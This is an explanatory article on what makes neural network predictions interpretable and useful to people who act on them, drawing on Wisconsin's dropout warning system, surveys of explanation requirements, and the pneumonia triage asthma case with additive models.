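# What an interpretable neural network needs when people must act on its output

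## People who act on a model's output, and the terms used

Interpretability in machine learning is the degree to which a person can understand what a model's prediction is based on. It matters most when someone has to act on the prediction. For example, if a school's software predicts that a student will probably fail, the teacher could arrange tutoring, call the parents, ask whether a night job is the problem, or do nothing because she thinks the software is wrong. The prediction alone does little to help her choose.

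From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran a Dropout Early Warning System that put a green, yellow or red label beside students' names. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, the score behind the label was the percentage of similar students in earlier years who had graduated on time. Red meant that the score plus its margin of error was below 78.5, so a student labelled red could still be likely to graduate on time. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, found that 70% of the high-risk group graduated on time, against nearly 97% of the low-risk group and about 90% of students statewide. Educators had little training in reading the labels. "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out,'" a district superintendent recalls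 in The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023).

The Wisconsin system combined several machine-learning models. A neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, can make the teacher's problem harder. It takes in numbers (absences, test scores, changes of school) and passes them through layers of simple units to produce another number, such as the probability of failing. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a non-linear function to the sum, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. It then passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the outputs are close to the known outcomes of past students.

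If the model were a single weighted sum, the teacher could see from the weight on absences how much each absence adds to the risk. A deep network has no such weight. The first layer mixes absences with the other inputs, the next layer mixes the results again, and the effect of one more absence depends on all the student's other numbers. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, points out that writing out the full chain of functions could "explain" any prediction but would be of no use to a human.

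### From a prediction to a decision

*The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations* (Swamy, Frej and Käser, 2023) defines an application as "human-centric" if a person directly uses a model's predictions in making a decision, and lists five needs that explanations should meet in such applications. The teacher's case fits this definition, as does a doctor's use of a risk score. A spam filter that deletes mail before anyone reads it falls outside the definition, and so does an automated loan refusal, because no person uses the prediction to make the decision, even though somebody bears the consequences of the refusal.

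To act on a probability, a school also needs a threshold, which comes from its budget or from weighing false alarms against missed cases. Wisconsin's education department set a statewide threshold of 78.5 but let schools choose their own according to local conditions and resources. A school with two counsellors could sensibly choose a different threshold from a school with ten, even if they agreed on every score. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) writes this kind of rule as "act if R(X) > t", where X is what the school has on record about the student, R(X) is the risk, and t is the threshold. The paper contrasts it with the rule "act if E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X] > t", where Y(1) is the outcome with help and Y(0) the outcome without it. The first rule sends help to the students most likely to fail, and the second to those for whom help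 would change the outcome most. These may be different students, since an hour of tutoring a week may not be enough to keep a student at very high risk from failing.

The teacher also has to pick an action, and even a perfect prediction can leave her without knowing which to choose. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of college students who may not return for a second year. One needs tutoring because she never learned the calculus her courses require, and another needs financial aid because he works too many hours.

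The simplest version of their model has two conditions, which can stand for calculus and time, and a student returns only if both hold. Suppose each condition fails independently for a quarter of students. Then about 44% will not return. Of those, three in seven lack only the calculus, three in seven lack only the time, and one in seven lacks both. Suppose also that an official knows exactly who will leave but not why, and can take only one measure per student. The official has to guess between tutoring and aid, and will keep three of every seven students who would have left. If each measure costs half of what a student's return is worth, guessing loses money and the official does better to do nothing.

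A calculus test is a much worse predictor, getting about 19% of outcomes wrong. But three quarters of the students who fail it have the time for tutoring to work, so tutoring those who fail is worth its price. Liu and colleagues prove that, in models with yes-or-no variables, a prediction of the outcome is never the most useful information for choosing what to do unless a single action is decisive.

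People who act on a score may know relevant facts that are missing from the data. Wisconsin's scores used the previous year's attendance, suspensions, moves and exam results, and the department told schools to treat a score as a "starting point for inquiry" and to add more recent local information. A teacher may know that last year's absences came from an operation and that the student has recovered. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) uses the psychologist Paul Meehl's term "broken leg" for the uncommon cases in which human judgement correctly catches an algorithm's error. An explanation showing that the score rests mostly on absences can help the teacher see that her information bears on it.

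It is hard to tell how much all this matters in practice. Perdomo and colleagues compared Wisconsin students just on either side of the cutoff for the high-priority group. They estimated that being placed in the group raised the chance of graduating on time by 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2% to 12%, so they could not rule out that the system had no effect. The system did sort students accurately. One explanation they offer is that schools lacked the guidance and resources to help the students it scored as high-risk. By contrast, in a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, a data-driven advising programme raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. The advising may explain the difference, but comparing one university with a state school system does not control for other differences between them.

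### Where explanations come from

A model is interpretable by design if its structure shows what a prediction is based on. A small decision tree is interpretable in this way because the teacher can follow its branches, for example from more than 20 absences to failed mathematics to high risk. Some neural networks come close. Camburu describes one in which a first part selects a few of the inputs and a second part computes the prediction from those alone. The teacher can then be sure that the second part did not directly use any other input, but cannot tell why the first part selected those inputs.

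A post-hoc explanation comes from a second method, which somebody applies to a model after training. Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, produce feature attributions, meaning a score for each input's share in the prediction. The attraction is that the model's predictions stay exactly as they were and its builders need do no extra work in training. The weakness has the same root. The explanation is a separate calculation, and it can be wrong about the first one. (Usage varies a little at the border. Swamy and colleagues put methods that read a network's internal gradients into a class of their own, "in-hoc", while Camburu counts some of the same methods as post hoc.)

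A model is not interpretable by design just because it writes a sentence justifying its prediction. Camburu showed that such a network could generate contradictory explanations for the same picture, such as "there is a dog in the image" and "there is no dog". When this happens, either the explanations misdescribe what the network computed or the computation itself is flawed.

Explanations also differ in scope. The teacher who asks why this student is on the list wants a local explanation, which covers one case. A global explanation describes what the model's predictions depend on in general. Only a global explanation would have shown Wisconsin's educators that race and eligibility for free or reduced-price lunch were among the inputs for every student, which the state's guide for schools left out. Staff in the Cudahy district first told The Markup that counsellors were "excited about this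 resource". The superintendent wrote "That certainly changes my perspective!!" after reading the findings.

Fitting a simple model, such as a tree, to imitate the network is an unreliable way to get both kinds at once. Camburu warns that a simple model can rarely reproduce all the irregularities of a complicated one, so its account of any particular student may be false.

### Who needs the explanation

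The person who decides, the person affected and the developer want different things from an explanation. The teacher, who has only the time between classes, needs to know whether to believe this prediction and what to do next.

The student does not choose the intervention. Liu and colleagues say that people in that position can only respond, appeal or contest. A student therefore needs to know whether the reasons for the score are fair and which of them can be changed. A true explanation may be useless as advice, because nobody can act on being told that their race lowered the score. Wisconsin students who learned of the system from reporters called the high-risk label stigmatising and discouraging. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (Swamy, 2025) adds parents to this group because the students are often under age.

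Developers look for faults that show up only across many students, which even a good explanation of one student's score would not reveal. The Markup reported that Wisconsin's predictions of failure were wrong more often for Black and Hispanic students than for White students, whereas Perdomo and colleagues found the system's predictions more accurate for non-White students. Both can be true because the first finding concerns the share of false alarms among red labels, while the second concerns the overall accuracy of the scores.

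### Judging explanations, and judging their use

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computed. Wisconsin's dashboard showed separate risk tiers for attendance, behaviour, mobility and test results next to the overall score, but these tiers were not a faithful explanation of the score. The attendance tier followed a fixed rule (more than 20 days missed) and did not measure how far absences had moved a student's score, yet a teacher who saw "high" under attendance would naturally take attendance to be the reason for a red label. The score also used the student's school and demographic attributes, which had no tier.

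Understandability is whether the intended user can grasp the explanation correctly. An explanation can be faithful without being understandable. A chart with a bar of −0.3 beside "days absent" may be faithful but misunderstood if the teacher takes the minus sign to mean that the student was seldom absent. Nobody can read the full chain of functions inside a network, although it is as faithful as an explanation can be.

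Other terms describe what the person does with the output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) separates trust, an attitude, from reliance, behaviour that an observer can record. A teacher can distrust the software and follow it anyway because she has no time to check. Over-reliance means following the output when it is wrong, as when she moves a student who would have passed into a remedial class. Under-reliance means dismissing the output when it is right. Appropriate reliance means following the output when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. The teacher would then act on the warning about the student who is failing and set aside the one about the student who had the operation.

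Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, about ten measured appropriate reliance only by comparing the model's advice with the final decision. By that measure, a teacher relied appropriately on the model's score even if she already thought the student was failing and the score didn't affect her decision. About ten others used a stricter measure, which records the person's own judgement first and then examines what they decide when the model disagrees.

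An increase in the overall rate of appropriate reliance can also mislead. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations in ordinary language raised this rate because participants followed correct advice more often. They overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7% of the time) as without them (40.0%). The paper cautions against treating the increase as evidence that explanations helped participants tell good advice from bad.

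Complementary performance, the most demanding of these standards, means that the person and model together decide better than either does alone. Campagner and colleagues write it as two inequalities, Pr(F = X) > Pr(A = X) and Pr(F = X) > Pr(H = X), where X is the truth, A the model's answer, H the person's unaided answer and F the final decision.

Suppose the model is right about 80 of 100 students and the teacher about 70. Both are right about 60 and both are wrong about 10. They disagree on the other 30, and the model is right about 20 of those. If the teacher always accepts the model's prediction, the pair scores 80 and she adds nothing. If she rightly overrules the model on 7 students and wrongly on 4, the pair scores 83. If she rightly overrules it on 7 but wrongly on 9, the pair scores 78, which is better than the teacher alone but worse than the model alone, so it is not complementary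 performance.

The gain from pairing a person with an algorithm depends on whether the person can tell when to overrule it. Campagner and colleagues derive a general condition of this sort. In seven clinical case studies, they also found a "dominance trap", in which people may stop correcting an algorithm that performs much better than they do, and the joint gain disappears.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) tested whether explanations help people reach this standard. It argues that the earlier studies in which explanations improved team performance all used a model significantly more accurate than both the person and the team, so people could raise the score just by deferring to the model more often. In its own experiments, with 1,626 users on three tasks, people achieved complementary performance in every condition where they worked with the model, but explanations did not significantly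 improve performance over simply showing the model's confidence.

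## Lists of requirements and how they are drawn up

An explanation that helps no more than a confidence score alone may simply be a poor one. Researchers have therefore tried to list what a good explanation needs. Their lists have much in common, but they are based on different kinds of evidence, and the same word can mean different things in different lists.

Swamy and colleagues judge post-hoc methods against each of their five needs:

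- The explanation should arrive in real time, within seconds, while somebody can still use it. Post-hoc methods often take tens of minutes.
- It should be accurate, meaning faithful, or at least come with a level of confidence. Most post-hoc explanations come with none.
- It should be actionable, so that the people who deploy the model can choose a suitable intervention. A post-hoc explanation is only as actionable as the inputs it scores.
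- People other than computer scientists should be able to understand it. This too depends on the inputs, and explanations of tables and time series are often hard for anyone but a data scientist to read. Users in fields such as healthcare, law and education prefer a mix of text and pictures, which the usual software does not easily produce.
- It should be consistent. Similar students should get similar explanations, and one student's explanation should not change drastically from week to week. Some post-hoc methods rely on random sampling and can give very different explanations when they start from a different random seed.

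These objections differ in strength. A faster method or machine can reduce slowness. The complaints about actionability and readability are about the inputs, so a network that is interpretable by design has the same trouble if it takes the same inputs. Swamy and colleagues accept this for one of their own proposals, InterpretCC, a network that uses only some groups of inputs for each case. They say it meets the other four needs, but in a breast cancer task its explanations name groups of measurements of cell nuclei, which a doctor cannot act on. Inaccuracy and inconsistency are more serious, because both can arise whenever the explanation is calculated separately from the prediction.

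Their other proposal, I2MD, compares snapshots of a model during training. It is too slow for real-time use. They count it as actionable because developers can use it to correct the training data, although a teacher could do nothing with it.

### Where the items come from

Swamy and colleagues present their list of needs as a position, supporting each need with a sentence of reasoning and one or two references. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, instead reviewed papers that called their models interpretable and collected the reasons given for wanting interpretability. He found five: trust, clues to causes, transfer to new situations, useful information for a human decision-maker, and fairness. In each case, the objective that researchers could measure, usually accuracy on test data, differed from what mattered when somebody used the model.

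Lipton concluded that "interpretability" names several different things. Even "transparency", understanding how a model works, has three meanings: simulatability (a person can step through the whole calculation in a reasonable time), decomposability (each input and weight has an intuitive meaning), and algorithmic transparency (we understand the training procedure well enough to know that it will settle on a single solution). A weighted sum of ten thousand inputs is algorithmically transparent but too long for a person to step through. Decomposability is fragile because a weight can change when other inputs are added or removed. In Lipton's example, the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs include old age. The weight on absences in a school's model could shift in the same way if the school added a record of illness.

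Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, began by asking why people find linear regression, f(x) = θ₁x₁ + … + θₙxₙ + θ₀, readable. They answered that its inputs are measured quantities, each weight gives the size and direction of one input's effect, and the effects add up without mixing. They then let a neural network choose new weights for every case, so that f(x) = θ(x)·h(x), where h(x) is a short list of concepts and θ(x) their weights. If nothing restrains the weights, they can jump between two nearly identical cases, and the formula is no more readable than any other network. They derived three requirements from this: explicitness (the explanation is immediately understandable), faithfulness, and stability (consistency between similar cases).

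They measured faithfulness by removing inputs one at a time, recording how far the predicted probability fell, and checking whether the falls matched the scores in the explanation. For stability they searched the neighbourhood of each case for the largest value of

‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖,

where e(x) is the explanation of case x and x′ is a nearby case. A large value means that a small change in the case can produce a large change in the explanation. In one test they added faint noise to a picture of a handwritten digit. The network's predicted probability moved by at most 0.0001, but the post-hoc explanations changed considerably. For explicitness they had no measure and showed example pictures instead, so the requirement that most concerns the reader of an explanation is the one with the least evidence behind it.

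*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) sets out four principles that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published after a workshop and a public comment period. A system should explain its output, the explanation should be understandable and faithful, and the system should keep within the limits of its knowledge. The lists above omit the last principle. A program that identifies birds, for example, should report that it cannot give an answer when a picture shows an apple, or a bird too blurred to identify. Likewise, a school's system would give no score to a pupil who arrived from abroad last week and has no attendance record.

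### Convincing explanations and true ones

Phillips and colleagues found that authors disagree most about how to weigh an explanation's accuracy against its meaning for the user. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers often fail to separate accuracy, which they call faithfulness, from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Suppose a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with sensible reasons that played no part in the prediction. The judge may be worse off than with no reasons, because the reasons seem to offer a way to check the prediction.

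Better decisions do not prove that an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine software that highlights words in a text to explain a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and so make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with what the model computed. People also cannot judge faithfulness by looking at the explanation, since anyone who already knew how the model reasoned would not need it.

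Researchers also disagree about whether models that are interpretable by design need testing. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Deep Learning*, hold that a built-in explanation is "without doubt trustworthy" if the model bases its decisions on it. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs verifying. Researchers treated attention, the weights a language network gives to different words, as a built-in explanation until experiments cast doubt on this. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, tested several self-explaining networks for graph data (items and the links between them) and found limitations in both the networks and the measures of faithfulness.

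The two positions are closer than they look, because the built-in explanation covers only part of what the network does. Swamy and colleagues want InterpretCC to guarantee its explanations with 100% certainty. That guarantee can cover which inputs the network used, but not how it combined them.

Jacovi and Goldberg think that perfect faithfulness is the wrong goal. Any explanation simpler than the model will fail on some input, so a critic can always find a counterexample. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given task or kind of input, and whether that is faithful enough for the intended use.

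### Actionability as the test

The most recent of these proposals, *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026), calls interpretability research actionable if its findings guide actions towards a goal outside interpretability. It defines an action as a decision that a person would not otherwise have taken, so an explanation that only confirms what a teacher was about to do would not count.

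They grade research on two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action, and validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps. "Schools could use these scores to plan support" is low on both. "Telephone the family when absences account for more than half the risk" is concrete, but its validation stays low until somebody tries it in schools and measures the outcome.

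Who acts matters as well. Orgad and colleagues distinguish five audiences:

- AI developers and researchers need analysis of individual data points and methods for changing the model's behaviour.
- Engineers who deploy a model need explanations of its errors.
- Experts in a field, such as clinicians, need explanations tied to the features they work with.
- End users need a broad rationale in human terms, and controls for steering the model.
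- Policymakers and auditors need summaries of the whole system.

The teacher is both an expert in her field and an end user. I2MD is actionable for the first audience only.

The paper's three criteria for people who use a model's predictions are task-enhancement, understandability and reliability. Task-enhancement means that explanations improve the person's decisions, speed or reliance on the model, which usually takes an experiment with people to establish. Reliability means that explanations stay much the same across random seeds and small changes to the case. The paper lists faithfulness only among the criteria for people who want to alter the model. This is a gap, because the random highlights that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined would meet the task-enhancement criterion. A teacher who wants to know whether last year's operation is the reason for a student's score needs a true answer about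 that score, and an explanation that helps on average may not give her one.

Orgad and colleagues blame the small practical effect of interpretability research on three barriers. Journals and conferences accept papers for new methods without asking for an application, and reviewers may dismiss applied work as "merely engineering". Many studies use small models and artificial tasks, or never compare their method with a simpler one. (On one benchmark, prompting or further training often steered language models better than interpretability methods did.) Finally, using the methods requires expert knowledge and access to a model's weights, which companies often keep private. Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who marked them as not actionable enough.

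The main objection is that nobody can predict which basic research will be useful. Orgad and colleagues agree, and ask only that the field track what its findings make possible.

The table sets the lists side by side, in their authors' own terms where possible.

| List | Faithfulness | Understandability | Consistency | Action or decision | Other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton | – | simulatability, decomposability | – | informativeness | trust, causality, transferability, fairness, algorithmic transparency |
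| Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola | faithfulness | explicitness | stability | – | – |
| Jacovi and Goldberg | faithfulness, by degrees | – | – | – | plausibility, judged separately |
| Phillips and colleagues | explanation accuracy | meaningful | – | – | an explanation exists, knowledge limits |
| Swamy and colleagues | accurate, with certainty | human-interpretable | consistent | actionable | real-time |
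| Orgad and colleagues, for use in deployment | – | understandability | reliability | task-enhancement | – |

### Requirements on the model, the explanation and the decision

Some of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what each requirement applies to. Li and colleagues sort the many properties in the literature this way. They treat fairness, privacy and transferability as requirements for the model, and faithfulness and robustness as requirements for the method that produces explanations. Plausibility and informativeness concern whether people can understand the result, and accountability applies to the system as a whole.

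A list of requirements needs a separate level for the person's decision, which includes appropriate reliance and complementary performance. Meeting the requirements at one level does not guarantee that those at the next are met. An unfair model can have a perfectly faithful explanation, which an auditor might use to discover the unfairness. A fair model with a faithful and readable explanation can still lead to a bad decision if a teacher has no time to read the explanation.

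Actionability is hard to classify because it depends on the model, the explanation and the school. The model has to use inputs that somebody can influence, the explanation has to name them, and the school has to have something to offer. One way to judge whether an explanation was useful is to consider only the decision and calculate how much the explanation could improve it, as a later case about flat prices does. The law adds requirements on behalf of the person affected by the decision.

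### When two requirements conflict

In *InterpretCC*, Swamy, Montariol and colleagues (2024) describe interpretability as a trade-off between faithfulness, understandability and the model's performance, and argue that most methods give up at least one. Post-hoc explanations are only approximately faithful, a network that selects its own inputs may pick a set the reader cannot make sense of, and a decision tree is faithful and understandable but may predict less well.

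Researchers still disagree about how strict the trade-off is. Phillips and colleagues cite Cynthia Rudin, who argues that in many cases an interpretable model loses no accuracy. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's results suggest that the loss can be small. Their network classified 99.11% of handwritten digits correctly when trained without a penalty for unstable explanations, and 98.7% with the largest penalty they tried. On other data, a small penalty often improved accuracy.

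Faithfulness and understandability conflict most clearly over the length of an explanation. Swamy, Montariol and colleagues use 45 features, such as the number of video clicks in each week, to predict whether students will pass online courses. Some networks compute a separate score for each feature and add the scores. Listing all 45 scores gives a complete explanation, but a teacher with 30 students would have to read 1,350 numbers.

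Showing only the five largest scores shortens an explanation but can make it suggest the opposite of what the model predicts. Suppose that each of the five adds 4 points towards failing and each of the other 40 subtracts 1 point. The total is 20 − 40 = −20, so the model predicts that the student will pass, but the teacher sees five correct scores that all point towards failure. A short explanation can be complete only if the model itself used few features, which is the approach InterpretCC takes.

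Consistency and faithfulness can also conflict. A decision tree that splits at 20 absences may apply quite different rules to students with 20 and 21 absences, and a faithful explanation has to show that difference.

When requirements conflict, the user's situation determines which one to relax. Phillips and colleagues point to the American weather alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", which leaves out why forecasters issued it. The short version is better for people who have to take shelter at once, but an engineer looking for a fault may need pages of detail.

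### Can a list be validated?

Most of these lists began as researchers' considered opinions. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) observed that researchers largely evaluated interpretability by the standard "you'll know it when you see it". They thought this was reasonable as a first test but that it could not settle harder questions, such as whether a model with few features is more interpretable than one that compares each case with a few typical examples.

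Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three levels of evaluation. At the most demanding level, real users do the real task. For example, teachers choose interventions with and without explanations. At the middle level, ordinary people do a simplified task, such as using an input and an explanation to predict the model's output, or saying what would have to change for the output to be different. The least demanding level uses a formal measure, such as the number of features, and involves no people. Such a measure is a stand-in for what people need, so it is good evidence only after experiments with people have supported it. The stability ratio of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola belongs to this level, and they reported no experiment testing it with people.

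Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggested deriving a list from data. Their grid would have real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns, and in each cell a measure of how well people did that task with that method. Statistical analysis of the grid could reveal a few underlying factors that account for the results, and those factors would be the requirements. They expected time pressure and the user's expertise to be among the things that make tasks alike. Filling the grid would be difficult because every cell needs an experiment in a real application.

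In *Unpacking Interpretability*, Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues (2026) tested a short list of requirements on solutions to a packing puzzle, in which items of different sizes have to go into bins. From psychological theory, they predicted that people would find a solution easier to understand if it resembled what a simple rule of thumb would produce, if the contents of each bin were simple, and if the display was ordered by size. They refined their measures in a first study, registered their predictions, and then showed 73 new participants pairs of equally good solutions. Participants' choices were related to all three properties, most strongly to the ordered display and the resemblance to a rule of thumb. Response times gave mixed results, and eye-tracking showed no reliable link. The results support the list for packing puzzles and for what people say is easier to understand, but the study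 did not test whether people would make better decisions with the easier solution.

Experiments of this kind cannot establish faithfulness, for the reasons Jacovi and Goldberg give. Establishing it requires tests on the model itself. In one test that Li and colleagues describe, researchers scrambled parts of a network's parameters and ran the explanation methods again. A few methods still produced the same explanations, so they could hardly have been describing what the network had learned.

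Surveys can show which requirements researchers have left out or weighted wrongly. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022) asked specialists and crowd workers how much each criterion matters in different uses, such as finding faults in a model or supporting a decision, and argues that evaluation should follow the use. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a study in which non-experts were unhappy with fixed explanations and wanted to ask questions in conversation, a requirement that none of the lists in the table includes.

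However, people's preferences are a poor guide to whether an explanation is correct. In *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Silva, Freitas and Handschuh (2019) report evidence that people prefer explanations that are simple, general and consistent with their beliefs, even when other explanations are more likely to be correct. Swamy and colleagues mention a similar result from their work with experts, who mostly preferred explanations that matched their prior beliefs. A list of requirements based on such preferences would favour plausible explanations over faithful ones.

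People are not always good judges of their own understanding. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) asked users to work out a software agent's goal from explanations and to rate their confidence. For one of the explanation methods, users' confidence did not correlate with their accuracy.

Much of the evidence from users is nevertheless subjective. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found 34 papers that reported 85 links between one property and another. Most of the links connected users' perceptions of a system with their experience of using it. A hospital choosing between two explanation methods could learn from these studies which one its doctors will probably like, but much less about which one leads to better diagnoses.

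## Pneumonia triage: an accurate neural network judged too risky to use

In the mid-1990s, researchers in a large project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Home treatment is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer than a hospital stay. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks made the most accurate predictions, but the researchers judged them too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression, which turns a single weighted sum into a probability.

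This meant giving up a good deal of accuracy on one dataset, where the network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. On a second dataset the network led by only about 0.02. AUC ("area under the curve") is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

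### The asthma rule

The project also tried a method that learns if-then rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could read the rules, and one rule gave patients with asthma a lower risk of dying from pneumonia than other patients. This was true in the data because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where effective treatment made them less likely to die.

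The rule was dangerous because the prediction was meant to help decide who went to hospital. A doctor who sent patients with asthma home because the model predicted a low risk would take away the care that had lowered their risk. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, since the prediction would have been right for them too.

The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same asthma pattern, and they knew ways to remove it, such as dropping asthma from the inputs or retraining without the asthma patients. They decided against the networks because there might be similar patterns that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment and did well, for example, a network could have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, and nobody would have known to look for it. Logistic regression had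 also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single negative weight that the researchers could see and set to zero or make positive.

Someone who already suspects a fault in a network can easily test for it, for example by changing the asthma entry in a patient's record and seeing whether the predicted risk falls. It is harder to know what to test when nobody suspects a particular fault. The network combines its inputs, so the effect of one entry can depend on the others. Testing every entry for one patient therefore proves little about the next patient, and a harmful pattern may appear only when a patient has two or three conditions at once.

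Even so, the project accepted a known loss of accuracy to avoid a danger it could not measure. Caruana and colleagues don't count the harmful patterns in the networks. A model that ranks nine more pairs of patients in a hundred wrongly will also send home some people who need hospital care.

### An additive model, term by term

Caruana and colleagues went back to the second dataset with a model that is almost as easy to read as logistic regression but much more flexible:

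g(E[y]) = b₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the predicted probability of death, p. The function g converts it to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), a scale on which any sum of scores corresponds to a valid probability. The baseline b₀ is the same for every patient. Each fⱼ is a curve that gives a score for every value of one feature, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ gives a score for every combination of values of two features. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms.

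The curves came from many shallow decision trees. After fitting the single-feature curves, the method ranked all 1,035 possible pairs of features by how much of the remaining error each explained, and kept ten. A model of this kind is now usually called an explainable boosting machine, or EBM.

Take an invented patient, a woman of 78 with asthma who is breathing fast:

| Term | Score |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.2 |
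| Age 78 | +0.2 |
| 36 breaths a minute | +0.4 |
| Asthma | −0.6 |
| Age and breathing rate together | +0.1 |
| Total | −2.1 |

A total of −2.1 corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^2.1), or about 11%. If the hospital admits patients above 15%, she goes home. A doctor who sees the asthma score can delete it, which raises the total to −1.5 and the risk to 18%, so the hospital admits her. A doctor who thinks asthma should raise her risk could instead change the score to +0.5, which gives a risk of 27%.

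*Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) presents software for making such edits on screen. In its example, the paper removes the asthma effect from a pneumonia model. It calls this edit conservative because one could argue that patients with asthma should score above average. The data cannot determine how far above, so whoever edits the curve replaces a measured number with a judgement.

The dataset had 46 features for each of 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died. On the 4,352 test patients, the additive model had an AUC of 0.857, against 0.846 for random forests (large collections of decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression. Without the pairs, its AUC was 0.854. The AUC fell by about 0.01 when the researchers replaced exact values such as age with the ranges medical experts had drawn up for the 1990s study, which suggests that much of the gain came from the curves.

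These results do not quite show that the additive model matched the neural network. The 2015 comparison did not include a network, and the earlier network's lead over logistic regression, about 0.02, was slightly larger than the additive model's lead of 0.014. The paper also did not report a result for the other dataset, where the network had led by 0.09.

### Neural additive models

In *Neural Additive Models* (2020), Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues replaced the trees with neural networks. Each feature has its own small network, for example one with three layers of 64, 64 and 32 units, and the model adds up the networks' outputs. The networks are all trained together. Because each has one input and one output, a graph can show everything it does, and nobody has to study its weights. The graphs are faithful because they describe exactly how the model reaches its prediction.

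A model that adds up a separate function of each feature cannot represent interactions between features. In the pneumonia data, risk rose with age among patients without cancer, but among patients with cancer it was highest for the youngest. The sum f(age) + f(cancer) adds the same amount for cancer at every age, so it must be wrong about one group or the other. Adding terms for pairs of features solves this, though the model would still miss patterns that depend on three features at once. Agarwal and colleagues note that pair terms would be easy to add, but they left them out to keep to the simplest case and warn that interactions might make the model harder to understand.

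How much accuracy this restriction loses depends on the task. In predicting deaths in intensive care, the neural additive model had an AUC of 0.830 and an unrestricted network 0.832. These AUCs were calculated from the precision-recall curve, a different curve from the one used for pneumonia, so the two sets of figures cannot be compared. In predicting Californian house prices, the neural additive model's error was 14% larger than the unrestricted network's.

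### What the doctors contributed

A readable rule let people see the asthma pattern, but they needed to know how hospitals work to recognize what was wrong with it. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) credits conversations between the computer scientists and physicians with revealing the likely cause.

The intensive-care model of Agarwal and colleagues produced a graph that looks like the same mistake, giving patients with AIDS a lower risk of death. Doctors thought this was probably correct, because AIDS is relatively treatable compared with the other reasons for being in intensive care. The two graphs had the same surprising shape but required opposite decisions, which doctors could not have made from the graphs alone.

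Readable models also do not guarantee that anyone will notice a problem. The 2015 graphs showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk too, perhaps for the same reason as asthma. The 1990s project had noticed neither pattern, although it had readable models. Caruana and colleagues did not test whether doctors given the graphs would find such faults or make better admission decisions.

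Errors in the size of a risk are harder to notice than errors in its direction. Suppose prompt treatment halves the danger of a very high fever. The model's risk curve for temperature would still rise, as any doctor would expect, but it would be too low at very high temperatures. Agarwal and colleagues found small drops in risk at blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225, and suspected that doctors start more aggressive treatment at those levels.

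*Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) calls the asthma edit a patch because the model estimated the risk of death under the usual hospital care, whereas an admission decision depends on what would happen if the patient went home. Suppose that 5% of patients with asthma die in hospital and 25% would die at home, while for other patients the figures are 10% and 12%. Admission would save 20 in every 100 patients with asthma and 2 in every 100 of the others, yet a model trained on hospital records would rank the patients with asthma as safer. Raising their score by hand corrects the order for this group, but the model's other curves still describe risk under treatment.

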